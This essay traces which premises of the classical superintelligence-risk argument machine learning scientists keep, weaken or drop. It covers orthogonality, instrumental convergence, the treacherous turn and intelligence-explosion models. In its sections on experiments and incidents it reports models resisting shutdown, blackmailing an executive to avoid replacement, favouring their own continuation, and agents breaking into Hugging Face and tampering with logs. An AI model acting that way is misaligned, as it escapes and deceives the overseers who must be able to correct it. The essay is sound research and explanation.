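# Which Premises of the Superintelligence Argument Machine Learning Scientists Keep, Replace or Drop

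## The classical argument and the scientists compared with it

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work, from engineering to persuasion. The classical argument concludes that such systems would, by default, cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, sketched the first steps of the argument in the 1960s. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the writer and self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom added most of the rest between 2000 and 2014. Much of this work took place at two small institutes: Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000 and given that name in 2012, and Bostrom's Future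 of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005. Many of the argument's early readers belonged to the rationalist community, a network of blogs and forums about better reasoning, or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern deep learning, began to warn publicly that AI could escape human control. Their conclusion resembles Bostrom's, but their premises only partly match his. A reduced argument is a case for catastrophe that leaves out or weakens at least one classical premise. It may be harder to refute because it assumes less, or its conclusion may no longer follow because it has lost an assumption it needed.

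### The argument in eight steps

The first seven steps are premises and the eighth is the conclusion.

1. Superintelligence is possible. Good, in a paper usually dated 1965, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.
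3. The first such system gains a decisive strategic advantage. This is Bostrom's term for a technological lead large enough for complete world domination.
4. Capable agents behave as expected-utility maximizers. They score every outcome on one consistent scale and choose the action with the best average score, weighted by probability; Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would be driven towards this.
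5. Goals are independent of intelligence. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis in 2012, and Yudkowsky had relied on it in 2008 without the name.
6. Most goals favour survival and resources. Omohundro described these shared subgoals as "drives", and Bostrom generalized them into the instrumental convergence thesis.
7. Human values are complex and fragile. Yudkowsky argued from 2009 onwards that a future shaped by almost the right values could still lose nearly everything people care about.
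8. Therefore the default outcome is existential catastrophe. Bostrom made this case in 2014, in a chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?"

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control, and much of the later literature is about whether anyone can meet that condition.

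Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), was the first of these authors to argue at length that a machine with harmless goals can still be harmful. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it, and his list included self-improvement, protecting one's own utility function, self-protection and acquiring resources. He thus left open the possibility that designers could prevent these tendencies. Yudkowsky, writing in the same period, also thought it possible, "in principle and in difficult practice", to build a self-improving AI with stable and benevolent preferences. The classical authors were predicting what would happen if nobody first worked out how to build such an AI.

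### How the steps connect

The list is a composite, and Bostrom's central chapter uses only part of it. The legal philosopher John Danaher set out that chapter's argument in numbered steps on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). The argument starts from three theses: the first superintelligence could obtain a decisive strategic advantage, almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, and most goals give a reason to acquire resources without limit. The interim conclusion is that the first superintelligence may have the power to shape the future, could easily have goals quite unlike ours, and would probably want ever more resources. A further premise is that people consist of useful atoms and depend on many other resources to stay alive. The first superintelligence could therefore have both the power and a reason to do things that kill everyone.

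The last step uses the word "could", but the chapter's title asks about the default. Orthogonality establishes only that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible. To show that catastrophe is the expected result, one must also show that designers are likely to end up building one with such goals. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book hosted at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, words the thesis cautiously for this or a similar reason. It describes catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion that is itself only a serious possibility.

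The more confident versions of the argument close the gap with the premise of value fragility. Yudkowsky's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (MIRI, 2013) compares a goal system that is 90% right to a phone number with nine correct digits out of ten, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar. If that is right, a nearly correct goal system is as bad as a badly wrong one, and a designer has to get the goals exactly right.

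Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, objected to the same gap in the argument. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, reports his example. Most possible combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane have at least one window open, but passengers should not expect to fly with a window open, because engineers choose the one combination in which every window is shut. What is true of most possible goals is therefore weak evidence of which goals developers will instil. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how good developers are at choosing goals, an empirical question on which machine learning scientists can speak with some authority.

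Another obvious reply to Bostrom is that engineers would test the machine before letting it out. Bostrom answered with what he called the treacherous turn. A friendly system would behave well during a test, but so would an unfriendly one that wants to be released, so good behaviour does not distinguish them. Danaher found this plausible but objected to its implications. If no amount of good behaviour counts as evidence of safety, then no test could ever show that a system is safe, and for all anyone knows a dangerous system already exists and is hiding its aims. He supposed Bostrom would accept that a long record of good behaviour lowers the probability of danger, but he did not find that qualification in the chapter.

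Where Danaher's version starts from the first system's advantage, Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, shows how Bostrom gets there. Sebastian Benthall, then at Berkeley's School of Information, broke the book into linked propositions. A machine built to serve some goal will want more intelligence as a means to that goal. Machines are easier to improve than brains, so it will succeed quickly. Rapidly accelerating improvement gives it a decisive strategic advantage, and since its goals probably do not match ours, the outcome is bad. The engine of the chain is a small equation of Bostrom's:

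dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is "optimization power", meaning the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. Suppose that the system contributes to its own improvement in proportion to its intelligence while outside researchers contribute a fixed amount, so that O = αI + β, and suppose that recalcitrance stays constant at k. Then intelligence grows exponentially:

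I(t) = (I₀ + β/α)·e^(αt/k) − β/α

Benthall objected to treating R as a constant k. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so that R also rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows at a constant rate. He concluded that there would then be no explosion and much less risk of catastrophe. He used an analysis of prediction to argue that R does rise. A program can perfect its own calculations and make full use of its hardware, but it must get better data and faster hardware from the outside world. That limits a sealed-off program much more than a laboratory that buys chips and data every month, and his paper does not claim to be decisive.

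The argument can still hold if he is right. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, restated it in a form that does not depend on an explosion. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) divides the argument into three claims: superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be about as bad by human standards as an empty universe, and such systems would be able to take control of the future from humans. Either of two possibilities would support the third claim. Superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly, perhaps after an intelligence explosion, or it might accumulate power and resources over a long period because it is better at getting them. Burden and co-authors also wrote that sudden progress was not strictly necessary, since several published scenarios of gradual progress end just as badly.

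Grace's outline also shows why the argument needs the expected-utility premise. For many utility functions, a system that maximizes the function will seek control of everything that might affect its score, whereas a system that only tends to bring about some result, as a thermostat does, will not. If advanced AI turns out to be more like the thermostat, there is much less reason to expect it to converge on seeking survival and resources. Grace doubted that commercial pressure favours extreme maximizers, because a machine that pursues its goal by every available means causes trouble for the business using it.

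Several premises support others. The intelligence explosion explains why one system pulls ahead, expected-utility maximization explains why a modest goal would turn into a drive for control, and fragility explains why the designers' good intentions are not enough. Anyone who drops one of these premises has to find other support for the claims that depended on it, or show that no important claim did.

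In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon gave a much shorter reconstruction of the argument, with two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. They objected that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is about general intelligence, which covers every human faculty, including ethical reflection. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has. They argued that a machine with general intelligence would reflect on its goals and see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong.

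Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He granted that such a machine could reflect on its goals, but argued that it would have to judge them by the goal it already has. A machine that wants paperclips would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and the answer is nearly always to go on wanting them. Häggström accepted that the machine would reform if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He thought it unlikely that all three conditions hold, and pointed out that the risk would be zero only if they were certain to hold.

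### Who counts as a concerned scientist

Concerned scientists are established researchers in mainstream machine learning or AI who argue in public that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Seven of them matter most for the comparison. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Andrew Yao, a theorist at Tsinghua University, won it in 2000. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Dawn Song, also at Berkeley, is known for research on computer security. Marcus Hutter built a mathematical theory of the ideal learning agent. Michael Cohen has worked with Hutter and Russell on agents that maximize reward. Yudkowsky, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, and Bostrom represent the classical side.

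The classical authors and the machine learning scientists have influenced each other. The classical authors took their picture of the rational agent from decision theory at a time when, as Burden and co-authors note, AI researchers were also modelling their systems as maximizers of expected value. Russell's textbook did much to make that model standard. The definitions of instrumental intelligence at issue in Müller and Cannon's dispute with Bostrom come from Russell and from Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The 2010 edition of Russell's textbook, in turn, discusses Yudkowsky and Omohundro in its treatment of AI risk, and his 2019 book *Human Compatible* directly addresses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Russell and Bostrom's agreement about orthogonality therefore does not amount to two independent findings.

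By 2026 the two sides were writing papers together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) takes up Good's old premise. Its authors include Hinton, Bengio, Song and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as well as Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that grew out of effective altruism. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* had already named Bengio, Hinton and Yao among those who warn that self-replicating and self-improving AI could threaten humanity's existence. Because neither job titles nor reading lists cleanly separate the two sides, the comparison has to rest on the premises each argument uses.

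Many machine learning scientists are left out of this comparison because they reject the conclusion altogether. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Someone who rejects only one premise, such as the intelligence explosion, can still expect a catastrophe by Grace's slower route. The idea behind that premise has support within the profession. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They write that many leading researchers expect AI to outdo every earlier technological revolution, because it will automate AI research and so speed up its own progress. The concerned scientists were selected for their conclusion, so their agreement that the danger is real is little evidence of what their profession as a whole believes.

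### Kept, weakened, replaced, dropped

A scientist keeps a classical premise by arguing from it in roughly its original form. A scientist weakens it by arguing from a milder version, either narrowing its scope or claiming only that it is possible when the classical writers thought it likely. A scientist replaces a premise by arguing from a different claim that serves the same purpose in the argument, and drops it by arguing for catastrophe without the premise or a substitute.

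For example, an author keeps the premise of a decisive strategic advantage by writing that the first superintelligence will be able to dominate the world, and weakens it by writing that some system might. An author replaces the premise by arguing instead that thousands of AI systems, each running some part of the economy, could together leave people powerless. An author drops it by describing only the damage that a badly instructed machine would do, with no claim about who holds power.

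These verdicts apply to scientists' arguments, which do not include everything they believe. Hinton, for example, may leave value fragility out of an interview because he doubts it, because the host never asked, or because he can make his point without it. "Dropped" therefore means that the published case does not use the premise. Showing that a scientist thinks the premise is false requires a passage in which they reject it.

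## Premises kept: independent goals and common subgoals

The concerned scientists change orthogonality and instrumental convergence less than any other classical premise. Bengio uses both as premises, Russell has defended both, and Hinton's best-known argument is a version of instrumental convergence.

### What the two theses claim

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, as *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* quotes it, is that possible agents can "freely vary" in intelligence and final goals, so almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The paper compares this to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but treats intelligence more narrowly, as efficiency in reaching goals. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it could be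 true even if no company would build a paperclip maximizer.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few subgoals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, gives the example of a machine that only wants to calculate digits of π. The machine would still have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove threats, because both would let it calculate more digits. Omohundro and Bostrom drew up overlapping lists of such subgoals.

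| Omohundro's drives | Bostrom's instrumental goals | Why they help with almost any final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting itself from harm | Self-preservation | An agent that no longer runs can do nothing for its goal |
| Protecting its utility function from modification | Goal-content integrity | An agent with new goals would stop working for the old ones |
| Modelling and improving itself | Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning finds better plans |
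| Acquiring resources and using them efficiently | Resource acquisition | Most plans need energy, matter or money |
| Clarifying its goals, acting as a rational economic agent, guarding its measure of success | (none) | Inconsistent choices and false measurements waste effort |
| (none) | Technological perfection | Better tools make most plans cheaper |

Omohundro allowed for exceptions, and his paper discusses some unusual systems that would want to change their own utility functions.

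An agent will not necessarily pursue survival just because survival would be useful to it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a paper on whether people could switch off a dangerous AI, the philosopher David Thorstad says the usual argument moves from "survival would help" to "the agent will probably seek survival" and then to "the agent will probably avoid shutdown". He finds two gaps. An agent may have several final goals, including respect for what people want, and survival may serve one goal at the expense of another. The argument for existential risk also depends on agents resisting shutdown when carrying on would be catastrophic, even though a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have. Bostrom's own claim was modest. In a passage quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), he expected agents with no intrinsic interest in survival to "care instrumentally to some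 degree" about it, under a fairly wide range of conditions.

### Bengio's route to a rogue AI

Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023) presents his case as a series of definitions, hypotheses and claims, so his assumptions are easy to see. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity.

His first hypothesis is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines. He writes that anyone who rejects it would have to believe in a supernatural ingredient or deny that intelligence consists of computations that could run on other hardware. The second hypothesis is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass people, because copies of a program can read far more than any person can and share what each has learned.

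Bengio then defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets and pursues its own goals, possibly as subgoals of goals that people gave it. He notes that understanding and controlling the environment helps with many goals, so it arises naturally as a subgoal, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

Three claims follow:

1. An autonomous, goal-directed superintelligence could be built. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, already produces goal-directed systems, and the two hypotheses supply the superintelligence.
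2. Such a system would be potentially rogue if its goals did not strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Bengio imagines people asking an AI to fix climate change. It designs a virus that decimates the population, because the instructions did not make clear what counted as harm.
3. A potentially rogue AI could therefore be built as soon as people know the principles for building superintelligence. Claim 3 needs only one thing beyond claim 1, a failure to align the system with human needs, and two decades of research suggest that alignment is hard.

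Bengio concludes that a system that could do great harm could be built, and he states that he is not claiming anyone will build one. In his chapter, Bostrom asked the harder question of what happens by default, which Bengio's three claims leave open. This makes Bengio's claims easier to defend, but readers need a further reason to expect that a rogue AI will exist.

The simplest reason Bengio gives is that somebody may want to build a dangerous superintelligence. If the method is public and the hardware cheap, a single person bent on mass murder could build one and give it that goal. Bengio contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which require huge capital and expertise and destroy one city or region at a time. He also points out that people found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months of its release. This scenario requires orthogonality, since a very intelligent system has to be able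 to take on a monstrous goal, but it does not require instrumental convergence or a designer's mistake. Garfinkel's comparison with aeroplane windows does not apply here, because it assumes that everyone choosing the settings wants a safe flight. The scenario does depend on wide access to the technology and on the failure of other people's defences.

The other main route is accidental. Companies and armies may give their systems more autonomy because autonomous systems perform better, and a system may then adopt a harmful subgoal while pursuing a harmless goal. Bengio's examples include an AI that turns most of the planet into computing infrastructure and a military AI that comes to treat enemy humans as obstacles to its assigned task.

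Bengio combined the two routes in a follow-up post, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, as a formula for readers to fill in with their own estimates:

risk ≈ P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D)

P_A is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. P_B is the probability that someone then deliberately gives such a system a catastrophic aim, and P_C is the probability that someone makes one autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P_D is the probability that existing defences protect us. All four assume no relevant change in regulation. If P_C were zero, the middle term would shrink to P_B, so solving the accident problem would not remove the risk of deliberate misuse.

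In the same post, Bengio defends orthogonality against the objection that intelligence and goals cannot be separated. He concedes that people cannot easily discard a goal such as compassion. But he points out that some people ignore compassion, nearly everyone takes on new goals at work, and AI researchers routinely change the goals of learning machines, for example by training a program whose only goal is to win at Go. Bengio keeps the premise in its original form but supports it with ordinary engineering practice, so a reader who finds Hume unpersuasive can still accept it.

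### Hinton, Russell and LeCun's objection

Hinton has made his version of the argument mostly in interviews and talks since he left Google in May 2023. A system that carries out complicated tasks must be able to break them into subgoals, much as a traveller to another continent first has to reach an airport. Hinton argues that a system with this ability will soon find that gaining more control is a good subgoal, even if nobody gave it a desire for power, because control helps with almost any task. His argument assumes that the system plans, but not that it maximizes expected utility. Instrumental convergence therefore doesn't need that second premise if ordinary planning is enough to produce it.

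Russell illustrates the survival subgoal with a robot that has been told to fetch coffee and cannot fetch it if it is dead. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and that someone will switch it off first with probability p. Its expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves its off switch alone and 1 if it can disable the switch without losing any reward, so disabling the switch is better for any p above 0. This calculation assumes that the robot cares only about coffee. Russell's proposed remedy removes that assumption, and he and his colleagues have worked on machines that are uncertain about what people want. For such a machine, a person reaching for the switch is evidence that carrying on would be a mistake.

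LeCun thinks this line of argument confuses intelligence with the drive to dominate. In 2019 he and neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that this drive comes from evolution. Natural selection gave it to certain social animals, and they argued that machines, which have no such history, will lack it unless someone builds it in. In a public exchange with Russell the same year, LeCun added that a robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, or without a way to add more later.

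The point about evolution does not refute instrumental convergence, which does not assume any instinct. A planner with no feelings about survival can still calculate that it must keep running to finish its job. Bengio gives this reply in his FAQ and adds that someone might program a survival goal. His May 2023 post grants LeCun's premise that evolution is what produces a drive for power, but replies that something like evolution is already at work on AI, because developers produce many variants of their systems and companies compete and copy whichever works best.

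LeCun's point about safeguards is harder to answer, and Bengio partly agrees with it. He thinks the safest AI would be a tool with no goals of its own, but nobody yet knows how to make sure everyone builds only that kind. They still disagree about whether engineers can write adequate safeguards and whether all of them would do so.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and co-authors proved several theorems about instrumental convergence in 2021. They worked with Markov decision processes, simplified worlds where an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that, for most reward functions, it is optimal to seek power by keeping a range of options available.

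For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room from which it can reach any one of three other permanent states. If the four states are given random rewards, shutting down is best only if it has the highest reward, which has a probability of 1/4. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of any of the other three states turns a reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. With n alternatives instead of three, the probability that shutdown is best is 1/(n + 1).

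The theorems assume that the agent acts optimally, that it cares about distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones, and that staying switched on leads to more options. "Most" refers to a count of possible reward functions. Turner and co-authors did not prove that training tends to produce the reward functions in the majority, so Garfinkel's objection about aeroplane windows applies again.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to connect this result to training. As Thorstad explains, they assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that gives optimal behaviour in the situations it met during training. The same swapping argument then implies that shutdown is unlikely in a new situation where it is one option among many. Thorstad rejects the assumption. He argues that a person who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake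 either, and that current AI systems generalize in a similar way, so an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests should usually honour new ones.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. According to *The Veto Variable*, he found some bias towards preserving its desires and towards choices that leave more options later, but none towards survival. He would give no better than even odds that such an agent promotes its own survival. His result and Turner's rest on different models, and the formal case that agents would seek to survive is weaker than the case that they would keep their options open.

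### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

Since 2025 researchers have tested for these subgoals in language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script, and they counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling the models to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown outranked every other instruction cut its rate to 2%.

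Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the instructions were the cause. For *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), the team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the call that would shut it down.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance over 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warned in advance and told to allow shutdown | 84% |
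| Told that shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| Told also that a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The last two sets of instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. In its written reasoning, the model often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle. The team concluded that the model was trying to finish its assigned task and that the test was a poor way to look for a survival drive. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade's researchers agreed that the models were trying to finish the task, although their own clarified prompts had not removed the behaviour in every model.

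A reader of the DeepMind write-up disputed what this meant, arguing that staying on to finish a task is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts, and that it is worrying even without a separate survival instinct. One of the study's authors replied by distinguishing narrow self-preservation, in which a system protects itself to complete its current task, from general self-preservation, in which it would protect itself in any context. If plain instructions reliably override the narrow form, it is a manageable engineering problem. The reader doubted that developers could keep writing a new instruction for every harmful subgoal a system might find.

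Tests that threaten a model with replacement are meant to examine self-preservation more directly. In a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, models read fictional company emails which implied that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Several models, including Anthropic's own Claude, tried to blackmail him. Most still did so when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and told them that the replacement had the same goals. Instrumental convergence does not straightforwardly predict this, because a successor with the same goals would pursue them just as well. However, some models wrote that they did not trust the claim that the replacement shared their goals.

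Uuk and colleagues reviewed this study and an earlier one and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. In the blackmail scenario, a model could keep its position only by taking a harmful action, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given or playing a role. The review covers models released up to mid-2025.

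Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, used a less dramatic setting. They gave 23 models 1,000 software-upgrade decisions, each in two versions with identical performance figures. In one version the model was the system facing replacement, and in the other it was the proposed successor. They counted a case as self-preservation if the model advised against the upgrade in the first role and for it in the second. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of cases. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and the bias was strongest when the successor was only slightly better.

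The design removes the ambiguity about competing tasks, but a model that argues for whichever side the prompt assigns it would get the same score. Another result fits badly with instrumental convergence. If models favoured themselves because they had worked out that survival is useful, more reasoning should strengthen the bias, but Migliarini and colleagues found the reverse. The rate for one Qwen model fell from 76.6% in its standard version to 33.2% in its reasoning version, and the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at its highest.

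## Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

The concerned scientists left the intelligence explosion almost entirely out of their case in 2023 but brought it back in 2026. Bengio's first argument that a rogue AI could arise does not use the premise. In September 2026 he, Hinton, Song and Barto put their names to a paper about what would follow if AI systems that do AI research set one off. They defend a weaker version of the premise than Good's, based partly on measurements.

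### The premise in Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Good's version is the shortest and most confident. He wrote that once a machine can design better machines than people can, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He did not discuss in that passage how hard each further improvement might be or how long it might take.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with popularizing the term "recursive self-improvement" and says he may have coined it. In his version, an AI rewrites its own program, so each improvement also improves the system that makes the next one. In 2008 he compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each fission triggers slightly less than one further fission on average, the reaction dies out, and if each triggers slightly more than one, it grows by itself. He thought an AI could cross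 a similar threshold and make an enormous jump in weeks or even hours.

Bostrom's equation, described earlier, sets the rate of improvement equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. After a point he called the crossover, the system contributes more to its own improvement than outside researchers do. From then on, every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. The speed of takeoff then depends on how recalcitrance changes, which Bostrom had to guess. He defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days.

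### From Bengio's 2023 post to the 2026 paper

Bengio's 2023 post replaces the self-improvement premise with a claim about the advantages of digital hardware. He hypothesizes that copies of a program can pool what they learn, which would take AI from human level to superintelligence. His argument also doesn't need an intelligence explosion to put one system ahead of every rival, because his rogue AI only has to be capable of catastrophic harm.

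In 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Song, Russell and twenty co-authors published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. The paper makes one remark about self-improvement, that AI progress speeds up further progress because developers use AI assistants for programming, data collection and chip design. A year later, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio, Cohen and others, said self-improvement might make a loss of control worse, but its case for danger did not depend on this.

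The paper by Chan and colleagues came out on 28 September 2026. Its authors include academics as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. Company insiders know things about automated research that outsiders cannot check, but their employers benefit when people believe that AI is advancing quickly.

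### How a workforce of copies could speed up research

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three feedback loops that could drive such an acceleration: software, chip technology and chip production. Chan and colleagues focus on software, which covers algorithms, data, code and training methods. A company can use a software improvement almost immediately, whereas a better chip usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

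As AI systems get faster and better at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce. That workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues estimate its potential size from OpenAI's chips for running models, which can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. The leading companies now employ thousands.

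That estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems. It also assumes that all the chips OpenAI uses to run its models, including those that serve paying customers, would go to research. Under the central estimate, a tenth of those chips would still be enough to run 2 million AI researchers.

Older technologies have had feedback loops too. Better chips, for example, power the tools engineers use to design the next chips. Chan and colleagues think AI could be different because it would do a growing share of the tasks in its own development, so each software advance would speed up more of the work. They calculate that once AI does all of it, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

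They list four frictions. Ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, and extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Research needs chips for experiments and data for training. Some tasks may resist automation. Finally, some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are, above all training runs, which can last three months or more.

The evidence that a feedback loop could overcome these frictions is mixed. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in 2025 that limited chips would make a software explosion impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must, because small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from some very small ones.

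The supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. Developers now rely more on tasks where a model can make many attempts and learn which ones succeeded. Programming and mathematics suit this approach. So does much of AI research, because an agent can change a training method and measure the result. Biology suits it less because experiments are slow and costly.

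Chan and colleagues show only in theory that automating software and hardware research together could, if fast enough, produce an intelligence explosion even when some tasks resist automation. They have no direct evidence on training time. Companies can partly avoid the wait for training by improving an existing model after its main training run, but nobody knows how far that method can go.

### How the claim differs from the classical one

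Yudkowsky describes an AI that edits its own program, while Chan and colleagues describe a company that runs millions of copies of a system, which together design its successor. The second process leaves room for outside control because someone has to decide to train and deploy each new system. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, consider putting independent auditors inside the companies, and develop ways to limit how far capabilities can rise in a given period.

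The claimed speed is also lower. In their main calculation, AI progress reaches ten times its present pace after about a year and a half, whereas Yudkowsky spoke of weeks or hours. Where Good wrote "unquestionably", they write that automation "might soon trigger" an explosion and that much uncertainty remains.

The explosion also does less work in the argument. In Bostrom's account it gives one system the power to decide the future. Chan and colleagues say it would increase three risks that advanced AI already poses:

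- Dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than defences. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture every dose of a vaccine and give it to someone.
- People could lose oversight. As they do less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice faults and less expertise to fix them, and a misaligned system could sabotage the development of its successors.
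- States, companies or branches of government could escape the checks on their power.

For the second risk, Chan and colleagues cite an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tests. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Chan and colleagues think more capable systems might keep operating outside their developers' computers, which at the extreme could lead to human extinction.

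The scientists have therefore kept Good's mechanism but weakened his premise. Bengio's 2023 argument does not rely on the 2026 paper, so anyone who rejects the paper entirely can still accept the argument.

### A model of the feedback loop

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to capability. Whether the loop accelerates or dies out then depends mainly on r, the number of times software capability doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

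To double capability, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling starts from a total that is already 2^(1/r) times larger, so it needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort. But the workforce is now twice as large, so it supplies that effort in half the time it would otherwise have taken. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter. If r is below 1, they get longer and progress fades.

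For the first doubling, Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, an estimate of how quickly software improvements alone now halve the computation needed to train a model to a given ability. With that starting point, ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, take the following times:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 240 months |
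| 1.0 | 1.00 | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 28 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 15 months |

An r of 0.7 gives twenty years of slow progress. An r of 1.2 shortens a period of nearly four years to a little over two, which is a large change but much less dramatic than at an r of 1.9, where growth is fast enough to be called an explosion.

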